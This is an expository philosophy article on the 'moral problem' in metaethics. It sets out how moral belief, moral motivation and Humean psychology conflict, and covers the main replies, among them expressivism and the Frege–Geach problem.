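# Moral Belief, Moral Motivation and Hume: Three Claims That Cannot All Be True

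## The three claims and why they conflict

The moral problem is a puzzle in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what kind of thing a moral judgment is and whether anything makes it true. It consists of three claims that are each plausible but together seem to contradict one another: moral judgments are beliefs, moral judgments motivate the people who make them, and no belief can motivate anyone without the help of a desire. The name comes from the philosopher Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still regarded the conflict as the central organizing problem of metaethics.

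Suppose Ana reads about global poverty and concludes that she ought to give a tenth of her income to charity. She seems to have formed an opinion, one she can defend with reasons and might have got wrong. We also expect her to feel some pull to give. The pull may be weak, and she may want a new kitchen more, but if she announced her conclusion and felt no pull, we would wonder whether she meant it. A moral judgment here is the state of mind of someone who sincerely holds that an act is right, wrong or required. Whether that state is a belief is one of the points in dispute.

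### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers usually distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire disposes a person to change the world to match the desire. The standard illustration is a story by Elizabeth Anscombe, which Sobel and Copp (2001) retell in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both the list and the detective's record include bread but the basket has none, the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping and should go back for bread, whereas the detective has made a mistake in his record and should cross bread out.

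Smith used the picture to define belief and desire roughly by their function. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so. A desire that something be so tends to survive the same perception, and disposes the person to bring it about. Suppose Ana believes that she gave away a tenth of her income last year, and then sees from her bank statements that she gave six per cent. She drops the belief but keeps her desire to give a tenth, and makes another transfer.

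Sobel and Copp identify problems with this as a definition. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could add that the driver must accept the appearance as accurate, but accepting it means believing it, so the definition of belief would rely on belief itself. Some desires don't fit the definition either, such as that of a fair-weather fan, who stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing. These examples don't undermine the ordinary contrast between belief and desire, but they make it harder to prove from direction of fit alone that no single state could be both.

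### What makes each claim attractive

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Ana looked for arguments on both sides and worried about getting the answer wrong. Suikkanen points out in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* that people who inquire this way assume there is a correct answer to find, which supports cognitivism. Grammar also supports it, since Ana can negate the sentence "giving a tenth is right", put it after an "if", or report that her brother believes it, just as she can with a sentence about rainfall. Smith treats such features as the main reason anyone finds cognitivism plausible in his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston.

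Internalism is the view that, necessarily, whoever judges an act right is motivated to some degree to do it. The evidence for it is that motivation closely follows judgment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, Connie Rosati writes that a person who judges an act right ordinarily has some motivation to do it, and that if she later decides that this act is wrong and another is right, her motivation ordinarily shifts to the other act. In one of Rosati's cases, a woman who thinks abortion is wrong joins protests outside a clinic, and a friend then persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. Similarly, if Ana came to think that she owed the money to a sick relative, we would expect her to lose her motivation to give it to charity and become motivated to give it to the relative.

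Rosati notes that some philosophers doubt whether moral motivation is as regular as this suggests. Even perfect regularity would not establish internalism. Children learn to care about doing right while they learn what is right, so motivation might reliably follow judgment in nearly everyone without being necessarily connected to it.

Humean psychology is the view that motivation requires a desire as well as a belief, and that no belief is a desire or necessarily brings one with it. Most beliefs do seem inert. A person can be certain that an antibiotic will cure an infection and have no inclination to take it, because she is healthy or because she does not care about getting well. Rosati reports a moral example from defenders of the view, in which two people believe that contributing to famine relief is a duty, but one writes a cheque to Oxfam while the other feels no inclination to contribute.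 If beliefs could motivate by themselves, the same belief should have moved both.

If the second person in the famine example sincerely judges that giving is a duty and feels nothing, the case counts against internalism at least as much as it counts for Humean psychology. Opponents of Humean psychology can instead reply that the two people differ in some further belief, or that a stronger contrary motive hides the effect of the moral belief in one of them.

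### The contradiction, line by line

Smith's formulation of 1994, which Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, repeats, is tighter than these everyday versions. With φ standing for any action, the claims are:

1. Whoever makes a moral judgment, such as "It is right that I φ", thereby expresses a belief about "an objective matter of fact", namely whether φ-ing is the right thing for that person to do.
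2. Someone who judges it right to φ is, "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal), motivated to φ.
3. An agent is motivated to act in some way "just in case" the agent has a suitable desire and a belief about the means to satisfy it, where belief and desire are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".

Ana's judgment supplies the remaining premise, and the contradiction follows in a few steps.

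4. Ana judges that it is right for her to give a tenth of her income.
5. Ana's judgment is a belief, the belief that giving a tenth is right (from 1 and 4).
6. Anyone who holds that belief about her own giving must, other things being equal, have some motivation to give (from 2 and 5).
7. Anyone with some motivation to give has a desire that giving would serve (from 3).
8. Anyone who holds Ana's belief must therefore, other things being equal, have that desire (from 6 and 7).
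9. Yet the belief and the desire are distinct existences, so a person could hold the belief and lack the desire, with everything else equal (from 3).

Lines 8 and 9 cannot both be true. This contradiction depends on the word "must" in line 6. Smith's 1994 sentence does not contain the word, but the 1989 symposium version explicitly includes "some sort of a necessary connection", and Suikkanen reads the 1994 sentence the same way. If the connection were only a dependable regularity, Ana's belief could come with a desire every time even though it could have occurred without one, and there would be no contradiction.

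Line 9 depends on the second half of Smith's third claim, the "distinct existences" clause. A philosopher could grant that all motivation involves a desire and still think that certain beliefs cannot occur without producing one. The clause rules this out when combined with Hume's principle that no necessary connection holds between distinct things. Star, in *Smith, Michael*, reports an objection by the philosopher David Brink that only a stronger internalism than Smith's, one without the phrase "other things being equal", strictly contradicts the other two claims. Smith rejected the objection, but whether the claims conflict depends largely on how strongly each is stated.

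### Hume's version

The puzzle goes back to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that reason discovers how ideas relate to one another and what causes what. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle a debt, but the sum affects what the merchant does only because the merchant already has a purpose. From cases like this, Hume concluded in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone can never be a motive. He thought the impulse to act comes from a passion, an "original existence" that represents nothing and so cannot be true or false. Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he observed that morals do move people, since the thought of injustice deters them from some actions and the thought of obligation impels them to others. He argued that an active principle cannot rest on an inactive one, and therefore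 that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

Replacing "reason" with "belief" turns this into an argument against cognitivism, but the substitution may misread Hume. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Rachel Cohon observes that Hume did not think all beliefs were products of reason, since some come directly from the senses or from sympathy. She adds that another part of the *Treatise* seems to allow beliefs about future pleasure and pain to cause passions. Radcliffe (2006), in *Moral internalism and moral cognitivism in Hume's metaethics*, argues that Hume's own theory of the mind lets moral judgments be both beliefs and motivating. "Humean" is therefore best read as a label for a modern doctrine that Hume may not have held.

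### Who gives up what

Anyone who accepts the derivation has to reject cognitivism, internalism or Humean psychology. In the 1989 symposium, Smith calls people who reject one of these claims "revisionists" and those who deny that the claims are really inconsistent "reconciliationists".

A. J. Ayer, R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard reject cognitivism. On the expressivist form of this view, Ana's judgment is a desire-like attitude, such as approval of giving or a plan to give, and the sentence "I ought to give" expresses it. Her motivation then needs no further explanation, because in making the judgment she is already motivated. These philosophers must explain why Ana argues and doubts as though she had a belief, and Hare and Blackburn each worked out an answer.

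Philippa Foot, Peter Railton and David Brink reject internalism. In their view, externalism, Ana has both a moral belief and a separate desire to do what she believes she should. Moral education gives most people this desire, but a person could lack it. Externalists therefore accept that there could be amoralists, people who make sincere moral judgments and are not moved by them at all.

Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy reject Humean psychology. They think that some beliefs motivate by themselves or bring a desire with them, so that Ana's belief about what she ought to do is enough to move her. Philosophers do not always stay in one camp. According to Suikkanen, Smith's 1994 list puts T. M. Scanlon among the externalists, while Rosati, citing Scanlon's 1998 book, counts him among those who reject Humean psychology.

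Smith accepts all three claims and argues that they only appear to conflict, because Ana's belief is about what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.

Suikkanen attributes the long stalemate to a point Smith made in 1994, that every solution requires people to give up a claim they find more certain than the theory that replaces it. But Smith had observed in the 1989 symposium that philosophers who reject cognitivism tend to admit they would rather have kept it, whereas many who reject internalism deny that it was ever plausible. Those externalists hardly see a puzzle, and a reader who agrees with them that Ana might intelligibly make her moral judgment and not care can reject internalism with little loss.

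### Moral belief without moral truth

Cognitivism, the view that moral judgments such as Ana's are beliefs, is easy to confuse with moral realism, which adds that some of these beliefs are objectively true. J. L. Mackie is the standard example of someone who accepts cognitivism but rejects realism. On the usual reading of *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he held that moral judgments are beliefs and that all of them are false, a position he called an error theory. In his view, when Ana concludes that she ought to give, she takes giving to be "objectively prescriptive", meaning that the nature of things requires it of her, whatever she happens to want. Mackie's model for this quality was Plato's Form of the Good, which those who know it cannot help pursuing. He thought nothing in the world has this quality, so he would count Ana's belief as false, however sincerely she holds it.

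Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, disputes this reading. Berker counts forty-six places where Mackie states the main thesis as the claim that there are no objective values, fourteen where it is the claim that there are no objective moral values, and none where it is the claim that there are no moral values. According to Berker, Mackie called the assumption of objectivity behind moral judgments false, but thought that moral values do exist, as products of human concerns. The textual case is strong, though one can still defend the position named after Mackie even if Mackie did not hold it.

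That position has no obvious place among the replies to the puzzle, and Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington criticised Smith's scheme for this in 2023. Smith answered that an error theorist can accept all three claims. He and the error theorist can agree about what moral judgments are and why they motivate, but disagree about whether any act has the feature that such judgments attribute to it. This answer seems right, and it means that giving up moral realism does not remove the contradiction. Even if Ana's belief is false, it is still a belief, and an error theorist still has to explain how it can move her to give.

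## Deciding how strongly to state each claim

Internalism and Humean psychology each have stronger and weaker versions, and cognitivism conflicts with only some combinations of them. Ana's conclusion that she ought to give a tenth of her income creates a problem only if her judgment is very tightly linked to her motivation and belief is very sharply separated from desire. Someone who first decides how strongly to state each claim may not have to reject any of them.

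### How closely motivation follows judgment

*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) calls the version of internalism defined so far "simple". On this version, the link between judgment and motivation is unconditional, meaning that no fact about a person's mental condition can break it.

Suppose that a month after reaching her conclusion, Ana falls into a severe depression. She still says that she ought to give, and means it, but nothing motivates her any more, not even to eat. If this is possible, unconditional internalism is false.

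Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, replies that such cases prove less than they seem to. Unconditional internalism requires only some motivation, however weak. Ana's failure to give shows that she had no motive strong enough to make her give, but she may still have had a weaker one. Her own report does not settle whether she did, because people are probably better at noticing the motives they act on than those that are outweighed.

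Eggers therefore designs a case with no competing motives. A man who thinks lying is wrong has to choose between a world in which people are honest with each other and a world in which they often lie. He will live in neither, nobody will know what he chose, he feels no sympathy for the inhabitants, and he has no prior desire to do what is right. Eggers finds it plausible that he would choose the honest world. An externalist has to say that he could not choose at all, but can accept this consequence. Nearly everyone we know cares about morality to some degree, so readers may imagine the man with the very desire he is supposed to lack. The case shows how little unconditional internalism requires, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes a moral judgment meets that requirement.

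Most internalists would rather add a condition. On the rational version, motivation necessarily accompanies moral judgment in anyone who is practically rational, so depressed Ana is to some extent irrational. In *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, Faraci and McPherson (2017) mostly discuss judgments about what one ought to do overall. They take "rational" to mean that a person's attitudes fit together, so someone who believes both a claim and its negation is irrational. If "rational" instead meant being moved by whatever ought to move one, the condition would describe good agents and tell us little about moral judgment.

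On the normal version, motivation necessarily accompanies judgment in psychologically normal people. "Normal" here means that the ordinary connection between judging and wanting is working, not that the person is statistically typical, and depression can disrupt that connection. This suits expressivists, who can say that Ana still has a desire-like disposition to give and that depression keeps it from showing. Faraci and McPherson compare such a disposition to the fragility of a vase, which remains even when the vase is safely packed in a box. Francén (2010), in *Moral Motivation Pluralism*, accordingly suggests that expressivism requires at most a conditional internalism. Supporters of the normal version still have to say which conditions are abnormal without just listing the ones in which motivation fails.

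Some people who are neither ill nor incoherent also seem unmoved by their moral judgments. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* gives the example of a moral cynic, who judges that morality requires something of her but does not care. Internalists can accommodate her by requiring only that the motivation occur at another time or in other people, a view that Björklund and colleagues call deferred internalism. On the lifetime version, Ana can make a moral judgment without being moved by it, as long as her moral judgments used to move her. A woman who once devoted herself to others and has stopped caring may still think a life of service is good, but it is harder to attribute that opinion to someone who has never cared about anyone else.

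The community version requires only that moral judgments generally move the people around the person making them. Faraci and McPherson imagine an alien society, Anethicalia, whose language is just like English. Its members say that they ought to save the dying and care for their children, but these conclusions never move any of them. Supporters of the community version doubt that the Anethicalians are really judging what they ought to do. Faraci and McPherson are unsure how much this reaction proves, since it is hard to see why a society would keep a vocabulary for matters that none of its members cares about. They also describe an exceptional Anethicalian, Sally, who plans her life by what she thinks she "ought" to do and acts on it. The community version seems to imply that even Sally isn't judging what she ought to do, because her neighbours are indifferent.

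Each weakening makes internalism easier to defend but less useful. Strandberg, in *An Internalist Dilemma*, argues that strong versions are wrong about people with certain mental conditions, while weak versions fail to explain how we connect moral language with motivation. If Ana tells her brother that she ought to give, he expects her to want to, and their neighbours' habits do not explain why. Francén reaches a more radical conclusion from the disagreement, that people may have different concepts of moral opinion, so that different versions of internalism or externalism are correct for different people. The puzzle would then arise only for some people's concepts.

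### Three theses in Humean psychology

Humean psychology, as defined so far, combines three theses, and a philosopher can reject any one of them and keep the other two.

- Motivation needs a desire.
- No belief is itself a desire.
- No belief necessarily brings a separate desire with it.

Someone who rejects the thesis that motivation needs a desire must hold that Ana's belief can move her to give even if she wants nothing that giving would achieve. How bold this is depends on what "desire" means. If a desire is any state that moves a person, the thesis is true by definition, because a belief that moved Ana would count as a desire. The thesis is open to doubt if "desire" means something narrower, such as a craving or a liking, since people keep tedious promises without either.

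Some philosophers accept besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires. Others claim only that some beliefs necessarily bring a desire with them.

The same name often refers to a stronger thesis, that beliefs cannot produce desires, even contingently, unless an earlier desire contributes.

### Which versions the argument against cognitivism needs

Expressivists argue from internalism and Humean psychology that moral judgments are not beliefs. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, who rejects this conclusion, states the Humean premise in a strong form, that beliefs alone neither motivate nor produce anything that does. He uses examples of amoralists to argue against the internalist premise, but grants that moral judgments can motivate by their own nature.

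Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, points out that this concession gives expressivists all the internalism they need. If every moral judgment is able to motivate by itself, and no belief is, then no moral judgment is merely a belief. Depressed Ana is not a counterexample, because a judgment can be able to motivate without doing so. Even a tendency to urge her brother to give, rather than to give herself, would be enough, since on this Humean premise beliefs can't produce that tendency by themselves either.

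The argument works only if beliefs cannot produce desires by themselves. Eggers attributes a weaker view to Smith, on which all motivation includes a desire but a belief may give rise to a new one. On that view, beliefs can motivate, as moral judgments do, so the argument does not settle whether moral judgments are beliefs. Going back to unconditional internalism does not repair it. Women can have children but need not, and mothers necessarily have a child, yet mothers are still women. Similarly, moral judgments might be those beliefs that do motivate.

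Whether beliefs can produce desires therefore matters more to a cognitivist than whether amoralists are possible. The everyday evidence for Humean psychology does not rule out that they can. The antibiotic example shows only that some beliefs occur without a matching desire, which leaves open whether any belief can produce one.

Eggers also separates claims about concepts from claims about human psychology. Suppose that the concept of a moral judgment includes motivation, but that the inertness of belief is only a fact about how human minds work. It follows that human moral judgments are not merely beliefs. Expressivists usually make the stronger claim that moral judgments could not be beliefs, which follows only if the inertness of belief is also a necessary truth. Experiments on human beings could not establish that it is.

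### Which combinations conflict

The table assumes that someone, such as Ana, makes a moral judgment. "All three theses" refers to the three parts of Humean psychology listed above.

| Internalism | Humean psychology | Consistent with cognitivism? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | All three theses | No | Ana's belief would have to guarantee a separate desire, and no belief can. |
| Unconditional | All except "motivation needs a desire" | Yes | Her belief can move her with no desire present. |
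| Unconditional | All except "no belief is a desire" | Yes | Her belief can itself be the desire. |
| Unconditional | All except "no belief necessarily brings a desire" | Yes | Her belief can guarantee a separate desire. |
| Conditional (rational or normal) | All three theses | Yes | She can have the belief without the desire when she is irrational or unwell. |
| Lifetime or community | All three theses | Yes | She can lack the desire now if she had such desires earlier, or if others have them. |
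| Judgments are able to motivate by themselves | Beliefs can neither motivate nor produce desires by themselves | No | Every moral judgment would have a power that no belief has. |
| Judgments are able to motivate by themselves | Beliefs can produce desires, but need not | Yes | Beliefs and moral judgments can share the power. |

The entries for conditional internalism need a qualification. They are correct if "no belief necessarily brings a desire" means only that some possible person has the belief without the desire. But Hume's principle that no necessary connection holds between distinct things supports a stronger claim. If belief and desire are distinct, adding a third distinct thing, such as good health, should not create a necessary connection between them. A healthy person could then also have the belief without the desire, and an internalism limited to healthy people would again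 contradict the other claims.

The contradiction disappears if the condition includes a fit between judgment and desire. Rationality may be such a condition, because not wanting to do what one thinks right may itself be irrational. This helps with the dispute between Brink and Smith over the words "other things being equal". Brink is right that these words remove the strict contradiction if they stand for rationality of this kind, but if they stand for background conditions unrelated to desire, the contradiction remains, as Smith says. An internalist who chooses rationality as the condition still has to explain why the desire fits the belief, which Smith tries to do through the content of moral judgments.

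The same qualification applies to the lifetime and community versions. If belief and desire are separate in every respect, a whole population could share Ana's belief throughout its history without anyone ever having a matching desire.

### Two unstated assumptions

To derive a contradiction from the three claims, we have to assume that somebody makes a moral judgment. Díaz observes in *Do moral beliefs motivate action?* that if all three claims are true, there are no moral judgments. Similarly, the claims "all unicorns are male", "all unicorns are female" and "nothing is both" are consistent, since together they imply only that there are no unicorns. Ana's case includes the needed assumption in the line where she judges it right to give.

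Denying that assumption is much odder than holding an error theory, which accepts that people make moral judgments. It also achieves little, because Ana is in some state of mind when she concludes that she ought to give. She argues for her conclusion, and it seems to move her. Even if her state of mind is not a moral judgment, a philosopher still has to say whether it is a belief and how it moves her.

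Jon Tresan questions another assumption, as Björklund and colleagues report. A planet necessarily orbits a star, but the same object could drift away, and we would then stop calling it a planet. Similarly, a belief might count as a moral judgment only when motivation accompanies it. Ana could then lose her desire but keep her belief, which would no longer be a moral judgment. All three claims would be true at full strength, because "whoever makes a moral judgment is motivated" would not imply "whoever has Ana's belief is motivated". Tresan himself prefers a community version, in which beliefs with a certain content count as moral only if motivation accompanies such beliefs in the believer's community.

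Faraci and McPherson illustrate the logic with "Tuesday beliefs", meaning any beliefs that someone has on a Tuesday. Such beliefs necessarily occur on a Tuesday, and we need no psychological theory to explain why. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, objects that this does not fit Smith's version of internalism. If moral judgments necessarily motivate people only when they are rational, something in the content of the judgment presumably explains why rationality makes the difference. Tresan's proposal also does not explain why Ana's belief moves her when it does, only why we might withhold the name "moral judgment" from an unmotivated belief.

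### Whether "believes" is too vague

Suikkanen argues that the puzzle has no answer because the word "believes" is vague. He starts from a dispositional account, on which to have a belief is to be disposed to act and react in many ways. His example is Sarah, who believes that eating meat is wrong. Some of her dispositions are theoretical, such as defending the claim and reasoning from it. Others are practical, such as ordering vegetarian food and feeling awkward among meat-eaters.

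Sarah's theoretical and practical dispositions agree, but those of Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn conflict. Huck concludes that helping the escaped slave Jim is wrong and resolves to turn him in, but he cannot do it when the chance comes. If a moral belief consists only of theoretical dispositions, Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong, as an externalist would say. If it consists only of practical dispositions, he believes that helping Jim is not wrong, which fits expressivism. If it requires both, he holds neither belief.

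Suikkanen accepts none of these rules. In his view, people can have any mixture of thousands of small dispositions. Someone with most of them definitely has the belief, someone with few of them definitely lacks it, and for a wide range of people in between, there is no fact about whether they have it. He thinks that amoralists, psychopaths and depressed people probably fall within that range, so examining them could never decide between externalism and expressivism. He adds that a cluster of dispositions is not a single state, so there is no point in asking whether a moral belief is a single belief-state or a single desire-state. He argues that other leading theories of belief allow for borderline cases too.

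This is a good explanation of why philosophers describe Huck so differently. But Suikkanen calls it only "likely" that the disputed cases are borderline, and he offers no way of counting or weighing dispositions. If theoretical dispositions make up nine-tenths of the total, a thorough amoralist has most of the dispositions and so definitely has the belief, as externalists maintain, but if they make up only one-tenth, he definitely lacks it.

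One can also restate the puzzle without the word "believes". When an argument gives Ana the theoretical dispositions, some practical ones usually follow. Suikkanen holds that any of these dispositions could occur without the others, so something has to explain why they so often occur together. Externalists and their opponents disagree about whether the practical ones would have followed if Ana had not already wanted to do right, and the vagueness of "believes" does not help to answer that question.

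### Whether there are two kinds of moral thought

Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, thinks that internalists and externalists are both right, but about different states of mind. He uses "moral intuition" to mean an appearance. An act can seem wrong to someone who doesn't believe it is, much as two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even to someone who has measured them. For example, a convinced utilitarian can have the intuition that a doctor must not kill a healthy passer-by for organs that would save five patients, and believe the opposite.

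Kauppinen argues that moral intuitions consist of emotions such as anger and guilt, and so motivate by themselves, while moral judgments are ordinary beliefs that can leave a person unmoved. For example, Huck Finn believes he ought to turn Jim in, but doing so does not seem right to him, and he acts on that intuition.

Most people's moral beliefs nevertheless go with motivation, and Kauppinen describes three ways this can happen. If Ana met a starving child, the same emotion might cause both her belief that she ought to help and her motivation to do it. She might instead come to believe, though not in these terms, that giving has a property that moves any rational person, and be motivated because she is rational. Or she might believe that giving is right without connecting rightness to any such property, in which case her belief will move her only if she already wants to do what is right.

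This reply to the three claims is a form of externalism, since internalism is a thesis about judgments. It improves on simply denying internalism because it explains why that denial seems wrong. When people imagine a moral judgment, they may also be imagining an intuition. The reply also explains how a vivid description can move someone without changing their opinion.

The intuitions themselves are still hard to explain, however. Kauppinen accepts that they have both directions of fit, since they represent an act as wrong and also motivate a person not to do it. They resemble besires, except that they are not beliefs, and he reports that Smith doubted whether a single state could do both. He replies that we can easily imagine someone who believes she ought to act but feels no pull to do so, while it is harder to imagine someone who feels no pull when it appears to her that she ought to act.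 This makes it more credible that one state could do both, but doesn't explain how.

Ana's case is also unresolved. She read about poverty, weighed arguments on both sides and reached a conclusion. If no emotion produced both the conclusion and the motivation, either her rationality turned the belief into a desire or she already wanted to do what is right. Kauppinen allows for both, so we cannot tell from his division which one moved her.

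## First option: moral judgments are not beliefs

An expressivist would reject both explanations of what moved Ana, because each assumes that her conclusion was a belief and that something else had to turn it into motivation. If her conclusion was itself approval of giving, or a plan to give, it could motivate her on its own. This also explains why people's motivation changes when they change their minds about a moral question. When a friend persuades the woman outside the abortion clinic that abortion is permissible, she stops disapproving of it, and that disapproval was her motive for protesting.

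Expressivists can therefore keep the whole of Humean psychology, and the strength of their internalism depends on which attitude they think moral judgments express. Smith thinks this supports expressivism less than it seems to. He held in *The Moral Problem* that the only argument for a non-cognitivist account of what is desirable is a "last-man-standing argument", on which we should turn to such an account if no plausible cognitivist one fits a naturalistic view of the world. If he is right, the case for expressivism depends on how well its rivals do and how serious its own problems are.

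### From emotions to plans

In 1936, A. J. Ayer held that moral claims express emotions, so philosophers often call his view emotivism (*Ethical Expressivism*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Charles Stevenson started from how people use moral language, and thought they make ethical claims more to influence others than to inform them. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare criticised earlier non-cognitivists for treating moral sentences as exclamations or disguised commands. According to Schroeder's *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008), Hare instead placed moral sentences in a broad family of prescriptive language that also includes commands. He held that to call something good is to commend it.

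These accounts mainly describe what people do with words, but Ana could reach her conclusion without saying anything. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard instead explain what a moral sentence means by describing the state of mind of someone who thinks it. In Blackburn's account, to think that lying is wrong is to disapprove of lying. Gibbard first described moral judgment as the acceptance of norms for action and feeling (1990) and later as a kind of planning (2003).

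What we should expect of Ana depends on whether her judgment is a form of approval or a plan. Approval can be weak, so she can approve of giving and still spend the money on a new kitchen because she wants the kitchen more. If her judgment is a plan to give, then when she buys the kitchen she has either dropped the plan, and with it the judgment, or failed to carry it out. A planning theory therefore has to explain how people can fail to do what they have planned, whereas a theory based on approval can treat Ana as an ordinary case of one motive outweighing another.

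### The Frege–Geach problem

The main objection to expressivism concerns moral words inside longer sentences. Peter Geach and John Searle raised it independently in the 1960s, and Geach credited the underlying idea to the logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. Geach's best-known example is this inference:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
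3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The inference is plainly valid. Someone who asserts line 1 expresses disapproval of lying. But someone can assert line 2 without disapproving of lying, since line 2 concerns only what would follow if lying were wrong. If "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from expressing disapproval, it seems to mean something else in the "if" clause, where it expresses none. The inference would then depend on an ambiguity. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares such an inference to arguing that because Barclays is a bank and banks are the shores of bodies of water, Barclays is the shore of a body of water.

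Cognitivists don't have this problem. In their view, "lying is wrong" has the same content in both lines, but the speaker asserts that content in line 1 and only supposes it in line 2.

Hare replied in 1970 that everyone has to explain how the meaning of a longer sentence depends on its parts. "Grass is not green" is true in different circumstances from "grass is green", yet "green" means the same in both, because a rule for "not" lets us work out when the first sentence is true from when the second is. Non-cognitivists could likewise give a rule for working out the attitude a longer sentence expresses from the attitude "lying is wrong" expresses. Nearly all later work follows this suggestion, but Schroeder points out that finding some rule is easy. We could stipulate that adding "not" to any sentence turns it into a promise to get married before July. The right rule must also explain why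 a sentence and its negation are inconsistent, and why line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2.

Some philosophers hoped to avoid this work with a minimal theory of truth, on which "it is true that lying is wrong" means no more than "lying is wrong". Moral sentences could then be true or false, and the usual logical rules would apply to them. Jamie Dreier's counterexample is an invented word, "hiyo". People say "Bob is hiyo" to get Bob's attention, and the sentence has the grammar of a description. We can stipulate that "Bob is hiyo" is true just in case Bob is hiyo, but that doesn't explain what someone means by "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton".

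The problem also extends beyond logic. We can hope that an act is right, wonder whether it is, or say that it might be, and expressivists need to explain every such construction.

### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn proposed that moral conditionals express attitudes towards combinations of other attitudes. On this proposal, if Jon accepts line 2 of the inference, he disapproves of the combination of disapproving of lying and not disapproving of getting one's little brother to lie. If Jon has this combination of attitudes himself, he is in a condition he disapproves of. Blackburn called this a "fractured sensibility" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*). Jon can repair it by accepting line 3 or giving up one of the premises.

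Blackburn's account explains why Jon is under pressure to draw the conclusion, but Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that it makes too many inferences valid. On this account, the sentence "It is wrong to disapprove of lying and not disapprove of getting your little brother to lie" expresses the same attitude as line 2, so it should support the same conclusion, but it does not. Jon might think this combination of attitudes is wrong because it makes people careless around children, and still think that getting one's brother to lie is permissible. According to van Roojen, Blackburn had identified the kind of incoherence found in someone who thinks murder is wrong and murders anyway. Such a person fails to live up to a moral judgment but does not contradict himself.

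Blackburn's later account (1988) avoids this objection by dropping the disapproval of attitudes. A moral "or" sentence now expresses a commitment to hold one attitude or the other. Line 2 is equivalent to "either lying is not wrong or getting your little brother to lie is wrong", so accepting it commits Jon either to tolerating lying or to disapproving of getting his brother to lie. Since he disapproves of lying, he cannot tolerate it, so he must disapprove of getting his brother to lie. The method extends easily to sentences that mix morality and fact. If Jon accepts "murder is wrong or stealing is fun" but does not believe that stealing is fun, he is committed to disapproving of murder. But every step relies on the assumption that tolerating something conflicts with disapproving of it in the way that believing something conflicts with believing its opposite.

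### Three places for "not"

That assumption is harder to justify than it looks, as Nicholas Unwin showed around 2000. The sentence "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong" has three places for the word "not":

- Jon does not think that murdering is wrong. He may have no view.
- Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong. He considers it permissible.
- Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. He considers murder obligatory.

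If thinking that murdering is wrong is just disapproving of murdering, there are only two places to put a "not" in "Jon disapproves of murdering". We can say that Jon does not disapprove of murdering, or that he disapproves of not murdering, but neither amounts to saying that he thinks murdering is permissible.

Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, proves that no choice of object for the disapproval will help. "Whistling is wrong" expresses disapproval of whistling. Suppose that "whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of something else, X, and that the two sentences are inconsistent because nobody can both do X and whistle. "Not whistling is wrong" expresses disapproval of not whistling, so by the same reasoning "not whistling is not wrong" must express disapproval of something, Y, that nobody can do while not whistling. Doing X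 then requires not whistling, and doing Y requires whistling, so nobody can do both. "Whistling is not wrong" and "not whistling is not wrong" are therefore inconsistent too, but both are true, because whistling is optional.

Expressivists therefore usually say that "murdering is not wrong" expresses a different attitude, tolerance. Schroeder accepts that this works formally but objects that it doesn't explain why tolerating murder is inconsistent with disapproving of it. The familiar kind of inconsistency between beliefs or between intentions comes from holding the same attitude towards incompatible things, such as intending to stay and intending to leave. He calls this A-type inconsistency. Disapproval and tolerance of murder are different attitudes towards the same thing, and he calls this kind of inconsistency B-type.

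The number of unexplained clashes also grows quickly. Thinking that murder is wrong and stealing is wrong is not the same as disapproving of the combined act of murdering and stealing, so expressivists seem to need a new attitude for moral sentences joined by "and", and another for the negations of those sentences. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept this and posit a new kind of attitude for every way of building a complex moral sentence, each with whatever conflicts the logic requires. Schroeder thinks they have listed what an expressivist needs to explain.

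### Gibbard's worlds and plans

Gibbard found a simpler way to describe complex judgments. He adapted a standard method in the study of meaning, which treats a factual belief as ruling out some possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. Gibbard pairs each possible world with a complete plan for what to do. A judgment rules out some of these pairs, and the remaining pairs represent its content.

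In the lying inference, complete plans fall into four groups, according to whether they rule out lying and whether they rule out getting one's little brother to lie. "Lying is wrong" leaves the two groups that rule out lying. The conditional premise excludes only the group that rules out lying but allows getting one's brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises is left with plans that rule out both acts, and the conclusion holds for all of them.

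The same scheme covers factual claims. "Lying is wrong or grass is green" excludes only the pairs that combine a plan allowing lying with a world where grass isn't green. The scheme can therefore handle sentences that mix moral and factual claims, which many other proposals can't.

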